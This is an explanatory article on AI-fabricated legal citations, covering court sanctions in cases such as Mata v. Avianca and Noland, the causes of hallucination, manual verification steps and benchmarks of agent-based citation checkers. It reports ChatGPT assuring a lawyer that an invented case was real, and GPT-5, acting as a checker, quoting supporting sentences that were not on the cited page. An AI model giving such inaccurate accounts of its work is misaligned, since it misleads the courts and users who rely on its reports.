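# How courts police AI-fabricated citations, and whether other professions can do the same

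## How courts came to police AI errors

An AI-fabricated citation is a reference to a court decision or law that a language model made up and someone then presented to a court as real. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text from patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Some of their output is false but reads just like the true parts, a problem researchers call hallucination. Lawyers, people representing themselves and some judges now draft with these tools, and courts have had to deal with the resulting errors since 2023. By October 2026, Damien Charlotin's public list contained 2,203 such cases, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026).

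Courts had no special law for AI errors, so they used their existing powers over careless documents and only later began to write new rules.

### What a citation does and what a signature promises

In a common-law system such as that of the United States, much of the law sits in past decisions. Judges explain their rulings in written opinions, and later courts build on them. A lawyer who argues that a deadline should not apply needs to point to a court that reached that result in a similar situation. The citation is the pointer. Here is one:

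*Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)

The names are those of the parties. The numbers refer to volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series, at page 1339, and the parentheses contain the court (the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit) and the year. Every part of the citation is in the correct form, but the case does not exist.

Citing a real authority is only the minimum. A position paper, *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), argues that a real citation is useless unless the authority supports the claim for that court, at that date and at that stage of the case. A real decision cited for something it does not say is a misrepresented authority, and it can mislead a court as badly as an invented one.

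In US federal civil cases, anyone who submits a document to a court, lawyer or not, certifies under Rule 11 that they believe its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. That belief must rest on "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The duty continues after filing, so a person who keeps pressing an argument after learning that it has no basis can also break the rule. Judge P. Kevin Castel set out these requirements in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the ruling that later courts cite most readily on AI-fabricated citations.

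A court cannot punish someone merely for being wrong about the law. If it finds a violation, it can issue a reprimand, require training, impose a fine or make a referral to the disciplinary authorities. The sanction must be no more severe than deterrence requires.

### Why a model can produce a citation to nothing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to match the distribution of a huge collection of text. Some features of text, such as spelling, follow a pattern. Others are arbitrary, such as a person's birthday, which can't be inferred from their name. Case citations seem to have both kinds of feature. Their format is highly regular, so a model learns it easily, but the volume and page number can't be inferred from the name of the case.

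Kalai and colleagues make the point precisely by comparing two tasks, generating statements and sorting them. Take a half-and-half mixture of valid statements and plausible errors, and use the model's own probabilities to label each one valid or not. Their result is

$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_iiv is the share of statements it would sort wrongly, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which tends to be small after this first stage. For arbitrary facts there are far more wrong answers than right ones, so the middle term nearly vanishes, and a model that cannot sort true from false must generate errors at about twice that rate or more. One consequence is easy to picture. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear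 there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. By the same reasoning a famous decision that thousands of documents cite is fairly safe, and an obscure one is not.

The second stage of training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this, because they give one point for a correct answer and none for an error or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score.

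Demir tested something close to this in law by showing models a passage from a court opinion and asking which of several holdings (the points a court decided) the passage relied on. In 1,670 items, the right holding was missing and the correct answer was "none". Six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. Most of them were small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so I read the figures as evidence of the tendency, not as error rates for the best systems.

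Newer models still produce false citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% were false for the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best model of mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. These rates include only cases that do not exist and names that do not match the reference, not real cases that the models misrepresented. The newest model tested is also a year older than the current ones.

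### Research tools that retrieve real documents

One remedy, retrieval-augmented generation, relies less on the model's memory. A search system pulls documents from a database and adds their text to the prompt before the model writes its answer. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate legal research in the United States, both sell tools that work this way.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put just over 200 legal questions to three of these tools. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated, giving false or misleading answers, on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, did so on 33%. All three did better than GPT-4 working without a database. The test dates matter because the products change. According to the 2024 preprint, the team tested the first two tools between 22 March and 22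 April 2024, and the Westlaw tool from 23 to 27 May 2024.

Magesh and colleagues counted as hallucinations both invented cases, which most people associate with the word, and answers that cite a real source for something it does not support. Many of the errors were of the second kind. The Westlaw tool described one Supreme Court decision as establishing the opposite of what the Court had held. When asked about the notable opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI offered a real case that a different judge had decided. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", and this citation fit that description only in the narrow sense that the link led to a real document. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a reader has to open the decision and understand it to notice them.

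Each percentage is the share of answers that contained at least one false statement. Longer answers had more chances to include one, and Westlaw's were the longest. Many questions dealt with points on which courts disagree or the law had changed, so the rates may be higher than a lawyer would see in routine work. However, the tools also did badly on general questions like those on bar exams.

The best public figures for the two market leaders, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, still describe products from the spring of 2024, so it is hard to establish what has changed since. LexisNexis released a second-generation tool soon after the test. In October 2025 Vals AI, the benchmarking company behind *VLAIR*, compared ChatGPT and three smaller legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with a group of lawyers on 200 US research questions. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal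 and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that the four products scored within four points of each other and did at least as well as the lawyers on accuracy. But the published results include nothing from LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters. At least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025).

Other evidence suggests that retrieval still leaves errors. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight research systems, none of them commercial products, on European data protection law and a national civil code. In the best system, 8% to 20% of answers contained at least one claim that the reference material did not support, compared with nearly half in the worst. Demir cites an example from legal practice, an October 2026 federal case in which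 the person who wrote several filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata's lawsuit against the airline Avianca set the pattern. He alleged that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim as filed too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

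Steven Schwartz did the research. He normally worked in state courts, and his firm's database gave him limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was a kind of "super search engine". Castel recounts that Schwartz first asked it to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the deadline. The reply took that position but cited no cases. He then entered prompts such as "provide case law" and "show me more cases", and got summaries and excerpts of decisions that did not exist, but never the full text of any. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing and submitted it on 1 March. LoDuca had checked its style but had read none of the cases.

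Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the decisions, and listed seven of them. Neither Schwartz nor LoDuca withdrew anything. Castel ran his own search and also failed to find them, and on 11 and 12 April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca got extra time by falsely claiming to be on vacation. On 25 April he filed a sworn statement that Schwartz had written, with purported copies or excerpts of eight of the nine decisions attached.

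ChatGPT had invented six of those, including *Varghese*. The supposed opinion named real judges, though one belonged to a different appeals court, and its docket number was that of an unrelated case. It began with a claim over a man's death, then moved on to a passenger who had missed a flight because of overbooking. It also cited other decisions that did not exist. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that the court had never issued the opinion.

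On 4 May Castel issued an order to show cause, which requires a person to explain why they should not face sanctions. The lawyers did not admit where the cases had come from until 25 May. Schwartz attached screenshots showing that he had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and received the answer that it was.

Castel held a hearing on 8 June and ruled on 22 June 2023. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. LoDuca had made no inquiry, and Schwartz had searched for *Varghese*, failed to find it and kept quiet. Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two men and their firm. He also ordered them to send the ruling to Mata and to each judge falsely named as the author of an invented opinion, with a letter and, for each judge, a copy of the fake opinion. He declined to order an apology, reasoning that a compelled one would not be sincere, but Law360's *Mata v. Avianca,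 Inc* shows that the lawyers apologised in their letters anyway. Mata's claim failed because it was filed too late.

The bad-faith findings in *Mata* rest mostly on what the lawyers failed to check and what they did after others raised concerns, rather than on their use of ChatGPT. Castel wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, and that the record would have looked "quite different" if the lawyers had owned up in March or April.

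### Oversight that nobody designed

Castel did not need a rule about AI to reach this result. The duty to inquire before filing and the problem it addresses are both decades old. Liu and colleagues point to a 2009 federal order that discusses a made-up citation. Language models made a rare form of misconduct common, and courts ended up checking AI output because it appeared in documents they were already responsible for.

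The duties bind the person who files a document in court. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was not a party to *Mata*, and the order required nothing of it. Sanctions may give lawyers a reason to check their work or buy better tools, but any pressure on developers is indirect.

Each court also acts only on the case in front of it. Castel could punish two lawyers and a firm, but he could not set a standard for chatbots or find out how many other filings contained the same sort of error. A false citation enters the public record when somebody looks it up and tells the court, and the court writes about it. Errors that nobody catches go unrecorded, so the number of recorded cases alone is not enough to work out how often models fail.

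The individual records can still be detailed. Castel's ruling quotes Schwartz's prompts, analyzes the invented opinions and reproduces *Varghese* as an appendix, so anyone can study what the model got wrong and how people found the errors. Such records raise three questions for judges, rule-makers and professional regulators. What do they show about finding a model's errors, including those people tend to miss? Do the penalties and newer rules reduce those errors? Could other professions use the same approach, even where no opponent has a reason to look up every reference?

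## Finding a false citation by hand

Avianca's lawyers searched for the decisions cited in *Mata* and identified the invented ones when they couldn't find them. That method detects only cases that don't exist. Anyone who cites a case claims that the decision exists, that it has the name given, that a passage is on a certain page, and that the passage supports their argument. A citation to a real decision can still be wrong about any of the other three.

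### Five kinds of error

Liu and colleagues, who work at Princeton, went through errors in real court filings and sorted them into five kinds.

The crudest false citation is to a case that does not exist. In *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, a federal case in Nevada, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited one such case, "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". A checker normally types the volume and page into a legal database and sees whether anything comes up. Here the plaintiff gave only a name and a year, so the checker has to search for those.

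Sometimes the reference is real but belongs to another case. A lawyer suing Colgate-Palmolive cited a Pennsylvania decision, *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*, as 2019 WL 1396975. In Westlaw, the Thomson Reuters database, that number leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a federal decision from New York. US government lawyers made the same mistake in an immigration case in Michigan. According to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*, the judge looked for their *Taylor v. Hott* and found a case with a different name. The checker does the same lookup as before and only has to read the case name on the result.

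A filer can also cite the wrong page of the right decision. A brief in *Gametek v. Zynga* cited page 67 of a Supreme Court decision when the right page was 68. A checker can catch this by opening the opinion at the cited page, but needs a copy with the official page numbers. About a fifth of the opinions retrieved by Liu and colleagues' test software had no page numbers or no usable text.

Altered quotations are harder to notice. In *Harris v. Take-Two*, the plaintiff cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Chambers v. NASCO* for a quotation about the power of courts "to police themselves" and to punish bad faith in a lawsuit. *Chambers* is about a court's inherent power to punish misconduct, but the opinion does not contain the quotation. A checker with the full text can find the error in moments by searching for the quoted words.

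The last kind is the misstated holding. The defendant's lawyer in *Jakes v. Youngblood* told the court that a Pennsylvania decision, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, required people suing for defamation to show the precise words and where they came from. *Blackwell* exists, but it contains nothing on that question. To find that out, someone has to read the opinion and know enough law to tell a bad reading from a debatable one.

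Liu, Stammbach and Henderson write in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database lookup is enough to catch non-existent cases and mismatched names, but catching any other error requires the opinion itself.

Even the lookup can cost money. CourtListener, a free database run by a nonprofit, had no entry for about one in ten of the distinct citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from federal appeal briefs (2,854 of 27,949). Most of the missing ones used numbers from the commercial databases Westlaw or Lexis. Commercial providers routinely charge up to $100 per query. Because free databases have such gaps, a blank result in one is weak evidence that a case is fake, much weaker than a blank result in Westlaw or Lexis. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) advises lawyers to consider also checking the docket, the court's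 own list of filings in a case.

None of these errors proves that the filer used AI. Liu and colleagues studied briefs from 2012 to 2021, before ChatGPT, and found more than ten mistakes by human authors. One lawyer had typed 216 F.3d 659 for 276 F.3d 659. The *Gametek* brief misquoted "so abstract and sweeping" as "so theoretical and broad", which looks just like a model's paraphrase. A checker who finds a mismatch should try correcting obvious typos before accusing anyone.

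### One citation from start to finish

The California Court of Appeal's opinion in *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025) contains a good citation to practise on. Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent, had sued over unpaid wages and commissions. The trial judge granted the defendants' second motion for summary judgment, which is a win without a trial when no important fact is in dispute. Another judge had denied the first motion because the defendants had not given enough notice. On appeal, Noland's lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, argued that a California statute, section 437c(f)(2), barred the second motion. He cited and quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* (2011) 195 Cal.App.4th 81, 86–87.

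1. Look up the reference. There is a real decision at page 81 of volume 195. An invented case would usually fail here.
2. Match the name. The decision is *Schimmel v. Levin*. A checker who stops now will report a sound citation.
3. Open the opinion at pages 86–87. The quoted passage is not there, but so far this could be a wrong page number.
4. Search the whole opinion for the quotation. In Mostafavi's version, the court says that the policy against repeat motions "applies even when the prior motion was denied on procedural grounds". Those words do not appear anywhere in *Schimmel*, or in any other case the judges knew of.
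5. Read whether the holding supports the claim. The decision might still make the same point in other words. It doesn't. *Schimmel* contains no reference to summary judgment or to section 437c.

The invented quotation was suspiciously convenient for Noland because it contradicted the trial judge's ruling that the statute barred a second motion only if a court had decided the first on its merits. The real law was against Noland, since the California Supreme Court had held in 2005 that the statute does not limit a judge's own power to reconsider. The appeal judges also quoted a bankruptcy court's observation that hallucinations are more likely when little or no real authority satisfies the user's request. A checker with time for only a few citations could sensibly start with the ones that fit the argument best.

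Other citations in the same brief fail at different steps. *Goldstine v. Liberty Mutual* appears to be invented, but Mostafavi gave it a Westlaw number, so someone who couldn't find it in a free database might blame a gap in coverage. *Peake v. Underwood* is real, and he cited it for the rule that a second motion of this type without new facts is frivolous and open to sanctions. But the sanctions in *Peake* were for a frivolous pleading, and the decision does not address second motions. Anyone who searched it for "frivolous" and "sanctions" would probably find both words and stop checking.

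| Error | Check that exposes it | Main cost | How a hurried checker misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Look up the reference | One search, plus a paid database if the free one has no result | Searches only for the name and finds a ruling that mentions the invented case |
| Name that does not match the reference | Compare the two names | Almost nothing after the lookup | Sees a result at the reference and moves on |
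| Wrong page | Read the cited page | A copy with official page numbers | Finds the passage elsewhere in the opinion and never compares the page |
| Altered quotation | Search for the exact words | The full text | Recognises the topic and trusts the quotation marks |
| Misstated holding | Read the opinion against the claim | Reading time and legal knowledge | Finds the right topic or a genuine quotation and stops |

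Searching only for a case's name can mislead because courts name invented cases when they punish people for citing them, as Judge Castel did with *Varghese*. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* discusses how legal databases now show these cases.

### Who is in a position to look

Checking a citation is easiest for the filer, who chose it, knows what it is meant to prove and has the legal duty to check it. But checking uses up some of the time the AI tool saved, and the filer can lose a helpful argument. Liu and colleagues cite several lawyers who told courts they had not had enough time to check. Mostafavi wrote his own drafts, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and ran the result through other AI platforms to look for errors, but he did not read the enhanced briefs before filing them.

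The resources for checking citations also vary. People without lawyers usually have no access to the paid databases. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US cases up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Small practices make up most of the profession anyway, so this doesn't establish that they check less than large ones. Large firms make these mistakes too. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell told a New York bankruptcy court that its staff had not followed the firm's AI policies when they prepared an emergency motion. Boies Schiller Flexner, the opposing firm, had spotted the errors.

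An opponent has the strongest motive to check citations, because they have to answer the filing anyway and a fake case damages the other side's credibility. They may also recover the cost of checking. In *Williams v. Honl*, Barago reports, an Oregon appeals court ordered the filer's lawyers to pay just over $8,000 to the people who had identified the errors, and noted their detailed billing statement. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations. Opponents who ask late may recover nothing. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, two defendants pointed out the invented cases, and a third asked for fees only after the judge had demanded an explanation. The judge denied the request, partly because the third defendant's reply had not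 mentioned the fakes.

An opponent's check can fail completely. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Court* describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which one side filed hallucinated citations and the other responded with its own. The judge found both sets and removed every lawyer from the case.

Judges and their law clerks, the assistants who review filings and verify legal arguments, have no side to favour, and they need the law to be right because they are about to rely on it. But they lack time. Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo, who sits in one of the busiest federal courts in the country, wrote that it had "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations". Judges who do check may check only the citations that matter. In a Minnesota case, *Nuvola v. Wright*, Judge Laurie Miller looked up the key cases to see whether she agreed with the lawyers' reading of them, and discovered after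 the hearing that some did not exist. This is a reasonable way to protect the decision, but it misses fakes on minor points.

Nobody appears to have published a count of who discovers false citations. Bloomberg Government reports only that opposing lawyers often find them and judges sometimes do. In Pfefferkorn's 114 cases, opponents, courts or both found them, but Pfefferkorn doesn't give a separate count for each. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* has columns for the court, the party, the AI tool, the type of error and the penalty, but not for who noticed the error. Judges often explain in their rulings how the error was found, so a researcher could work out at least a rough split by reading them.

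### Noland and the lawyers who did not look

In *Noland*, the court itself noticed the false quotations. Of the 23 case quotations in Mostafavi's opening brief, 21 were fabricated, and his reply brief contained many more. A few of the cases did not exist, and others were about something else. When the judges ordered him to explain, he said he had not known that AI tools invent sources, and he argued that the errors were isolated and most of the citations accurate. The judges accepted that he had not meant to deceive them but rejected the rest of his explanation.

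On 12 September 2025 the judges ordered Noland's lawyer to pay $10,000 to the court, give her a copy of the opinion and certify that he had done so. They also told the clerk to send a copy to the State Bar. They could have struck the brief or dismissed the appeal, but they decided it on its merits because the defendants had answered Noland's arguments and nothing indicated that she knew what her lawyer had done. She lost the appeal. No California court had addressed the problem before, and the judges published the opinion to warn lawyers that they must personally read and verify every citation they file.

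The defendants also asked for their legal fees. The court refused, partly because they had not alerted it to the fabrications and seemed to have learned of them only from its order to Mostafavi. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) law library singled this out as the new element in an otherwise familiar case. But the judges also had a more ordinary reason: the defendants had never stated their fees under oath. *Noland* is therefore weaker authority for a duty to check the other side's citations than its reputation suggests.

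Garcia Marmolejo had already told the City of Laredo in July 2025 that it could have flagged its opponent's fictitious citations and that she expected parties to do so. The criticism became sharper after *Noland*. In *Nuvola*, Miller found it troubling that the opposing lawyer had not read the cases cited against him, and wrote that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense". In March 2026, the federal appeals court in Chicago wrote in *Dec v. Mullin* that the opposing lawyers' failure to catch the errors "also gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree". In *Landberg v. City of New York*, the New York appeal judges had found at least three apparently fictitious cases and ten misrepresented ones in the plaintiff's brief, and at the hearing they asked the lawyers for both defendants why they had said nothing. The city's lawyer said she had focused on her own client's issue.

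In these cases the opposing lawyers were only criticized. Joan Pablo Torres Campos fared worse in a dispute over shared custody of a dog. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* reports that his former partner's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. His own lawyer failed to notice, then drafted a proposed order that relied on the same cases, and the trial judge adopted it. In March 2026 a California appeals court agreed that the trial judge had been wrong to rely on them, but held that Torres Campos had forfeited the complaint because his lawyer had never objected and had put the fake cases into the draft order herself.

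Whether lawyers have a duty to check an opponent's citations is still doubtful. Rule 11 covers people who sign or argue for a filing, not those who receive it. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* explains that US lawyers must report serious misconduct they know about but have no general duty to investigate what an opponent files. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that sanctioning lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be "somewhat of a slippery slope".

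In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side*, law professor Eugene Volokh explains that he at first saw no need to check every citation in an opponent's filing. A lawyer will naturally read any case that is critical to the other side's argument, but many citations support minor points that nobody disputes, and clients pay for the time spent tracing them. Software that checks in bulk only partly helps, because a lawyer still has to examine each citation it flags, rule out typos and write up what is left. Volokh has since concluded that lawyers with Westlaw should run its checking tool on their opponents' filings too, because enough judges are annoyed when lawyers don't point out the other side's fake citations. He doubts that anyone will face sanctions for missing one.

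His point about cost still seems right to me for minor citations. Fee awards don't fully answer it, because a lawyer can recover money only after finding a false citation, and the client pays for every check of a clean brief. But a lawyer can hardly answer the other side's argument without reading the cases it depends on, and that reading alone would have exposed the false authority in *Nuvola*.

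### Absence is quick to establish

An invented case is the easiest of these errors to prove. If one search doesn't find the case, checking a second database more or less settles whether it exists. A misstated holding is harder to prove because somebody has to read an opinion that may run to dozens of pages, and the filer can reply that they read it differently.

Courts still find many of these misstatements. Demir reports that in 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%) on Charlotin's list in October 2026, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. Misstatements are harder to catch than that share suggests, because one matter can contain several kinds of error. Charlotin's entry for *Mata*, for example, lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented decisions. Once a fake turns up, people read the rest of the filing much more carefully than they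 would if every case were real. The misstatements in some of the 933 matters therefore probably came to light only because the same filing contained an invented case.

A careless correction can make an error harder to find. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case from November 2026 in which a lawyer removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief. A text search would have exposed the fabricated quotations, but once the quotation marks were gone, someone had to read the cases to find the errors.

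## Checking citations with software

Software can now attempt every step of a citation check. It is good at looking up references and less reliable at judging whether a passage supports a claim.

The simplest tools only check whether a citation exists. Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, has a free search page that takes one citation at a time. Since 2024 it has also offered developers a service that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags any it can't find (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Westlaw and LexisNexis also accept whole briefs, as the Chicago appeals court reminded lawyers in *Dec v. Mullin*, where it said that checking is "easier now than ever" (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient*).

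Even comparing two names can go wrong. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a trial in which the tool marked a real decision, *Detroit Free Press Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Justice*, as invalid because the database spelled out "United States Department of Justice". The reviewer didn't mind, preferring a few unnecessary warnings to a missed fake. That preference makes sense for someone checking one brief of their own, but anyone who checks thousands would have many unnecessary warnings to review.

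### How an agent checks an excerpt

To check quotations and holdings, software can use an agent, a language model that uses tools repeatedly and chooses each action in light of what the last one returned. Liu and colleagues built one that works through a short excerpt from a brief:

1. Extract each citation, along with any quotation and legal claim attached to it.
2. Look up the reference in CourtListener.
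3. If nothing comes back, search CourtListener by keyword or search the web.
4. If the case is there, download the opinion, search it for the quoted words and read the relevant lines.
5. After every action, update a written record that marks each item as correct, hallucinated or pending.
6. Stop when the record is complete, or after 30 actions.

One excerpt cited *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, a real but unpublished decision. CourtListener had no entry for that number. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, searched the web and found a federal court document that cited the same case. It found nothing on Google Scholar, but correctly treated this as a gap in coverage and marked the citation as genuine.

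That reasoning was safe for a brief written before ChatGPT. It is riskier now that courts name invented cases in their own rulings.

### The LePhantomCite benchmark

To measure how well such agents work, Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a benchmark of 1,300 excerpts with 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them known to be false. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, and inserted errors into half of those excerpts. The other 300 are statements of a case's main holding that language models had written for an earlier study. Liu and colleagues checked each statement in Westlaw and found that only 42 were right.

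The table shows how they made each kind of error and what share of them three models found when running as agents.

| Error | How Liu and colleagues made it | Number | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Invented a series of law reports and picked random volume and page numbers | 158 | 100% | 100% | 58.1% |
| Name that does not match the reference | Swapped in the name or reference of another real case | 189 | 100% | 100% | 49.1% |
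| Wrong page | Changed the page to an earlier one in the same opinion | 177 | 52.8% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Altered quotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 167 | 95.2% | 78.6% | 31.0% |
| Misstated holding | Changed the legal claim, or used a model's own wrong statement | 416 | 83.2% | 60.3% | 45.8% |

The perfect scores in the first row come from an easy test. A citation such as "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183" refers to a series of reports that doesn't exist, so a program with a list of the real series could reject it without searching for the case. That check would not have caught the fake *Varghese* citation in *Mata*, which used a real series.

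A checker's recall is the share of real errors that it finds, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are real errors. On the 390 excerpts that Liu and colleagues held back for testing, the GPT-5 agent had 84.4% recall and 40.8% precision, so about three in five of its alarms were false. Without tools, GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, running the Opus 4.8 model, had lower recall than the GPT-5 agent (62.8%) but higher precision (76.1%). It found 93.5% of the non-existent citations but only 66.4% of the misstated holdings.

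Liu and colleagues attribute 36.7% of GPT-5's misses to the limit of 30 actions per run. The typical excerpt had only two citations, yet GPT-5 averaged 15.3 actions and reached the limit in 29.5% of runs. In 39.7% of runs, it looked up the same citation more than once, usually after failing to find it, when it could have concluded that the case was fake. In 8.2%, it searched again for a passage it had already found, and a failed second search sometimes cast doubt on a correct result. Another 30.6% of misses came from unreliable behavior, such as giving an answer in the wrong format or stopping before it had checked everything.

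A higher limit would help with the first problem, but full briefs would make both problems worse. The longest brief Liu and colleagues collected has 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations.

### Results from later models

GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and models newer than both GPT-5 and Opus 4.8 are now in use. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reports the closest later test, which ran fourteen model configurations, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on real citations from court opinions and briefs. Each model received a passage with one citation marked, plus the text of the cited page or opinion, and had to determine whether that text supported the passage.

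When Verma replaced a citation with one to an unrelated case, the models detected the error 93% to 100% of the time. When Verma changed only the page number, they detected 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% of those in briefs. Some of the altered pages may have supported the claim by chance, so the true detection rates could be somewhat higher.

This helps explain the weak page scores on LePhantomCite. In a blog post about an earlier round of results, Liu and colleagues blamed missing page numbers in free databases and said model capability was not the cause. But Verma's models accepted many wrong pages even though they were given the right text, so better access would fix only part of the problem.

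GPT-5's errors also show that a checker's explanations can be unreliable. In one item, the passage was about reading statements in context, while the cited page described competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and quoted a supporting sentence that wasn't on the page. It invented a similar justification for about two-thirds of the page errors it missed. When Verma then told the models to confirm that quoted words appeared in the text, they caught more wrong pages but also rejected more valid citations.

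### How many alarms would be real

About a quarter of the citations in the LePhantomCite benchmark are false, far more than in an ordinary stack of filings. Precision depends heavily on this base rate, so a checker whose alarms are mostly correct on the benchmark could produce mostly false alarms in a courthouse.

To see the effect, start by working out how often the checker flags a correct citation. The benchmark has 1,107 false citations and 3,392 correct ones. If GPT-5 finds 84.4% of the false ones, it raises about 934 real alarms. Those make up 40.8% of all its alarms, so the total is about 2,290, of which 1,356 are false. That is 40 false alarms for every 100 correct citations. In general, with recall *r*, precision *p*, and *F* false and *C* correct citations, the false-alarm rate is

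$$f = r \cdot \frac{1-p}{p} \cdot \frac{F}{C}$$

and if a share *b* of the citations in ordinary filings is false, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose 2% of citations are false, so 1,000 citations include 20 false ones. The 2% is illustrative, because nobody has measured the rate across ordinary filings.

| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
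| False alarms per 100 correct citations | about 40 | about 6.4 |
| Real alarms in 1,000 citations | 17 | 13 |
| False alarms in 1,000 citations | 392 | 63 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 4% | 17% |

The conversion is rough. Liu and colleagues scored matching segments of text, not whole citations, and one citation can contain a reference, a quotation and a legal claim that are each flagged separately. Several false alarms may therefore come from one citation, in which case 40% is too high. The calculation also assumes that the test excerpts have the same mix of errors as the full benchmark.

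Verma measured the false-alarm rate per valid citation directly, which provides a check. In briefs, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 14.4% of valid citations and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 5.4%, the lowest rate of any model tested. Their task was easier because they didn't have to find the opinion. But even if they had caught all 20 bad citations, only 12% of GPT-5's alarms and 27% of Opus 4.6's would have been correct. The exact share is uncertain, but if 2% of citations are bad, most alarms from any of these systems would be false.

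Someone who wants at least half of a tool's alarms to be real at that base rate needs one that wrongly flags no more than about 1.6% of correct citations, assuming it finds 80% of the errors.

The same tools are much more useful on a filing that is already under suspicion. If half of its citations are false, about 68% of GPT-5's alarms and 91% of Claude Code's would be correct. Filevine, a legal software company, tested its own checker on filings from cases in which judges had already identified problems linked to AI. *Solving Hallucinations with LOIS* reports that the tool flagged 38.2% of 2,073 citations and rated 8.4% as severe, and that every document had at least one flag. That sample can't show how many alarms the tool would raise on a clean brief.

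### Requiring two models to agree

Demir's test also shows what a second model can add. In 1,670 of its 5,314 items, a similarly worded holding from another case replaced the correct one, so the right answer was "none". The six text-generating models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. In one example about remedies in a bankruptcy case, all six chose the replacement.

Demir also tested four decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. The most cautious, Jev, which TypeSafe released in September 2026, chose a wrong holding in 30% of the items with no right answer. But it also answered "none" in 26% of the items where the right holding was available, while every text-generating model did so in fewer than 8%. A user can adjust this balance by setting how high the probability of "none" must be before it counts as the answer.

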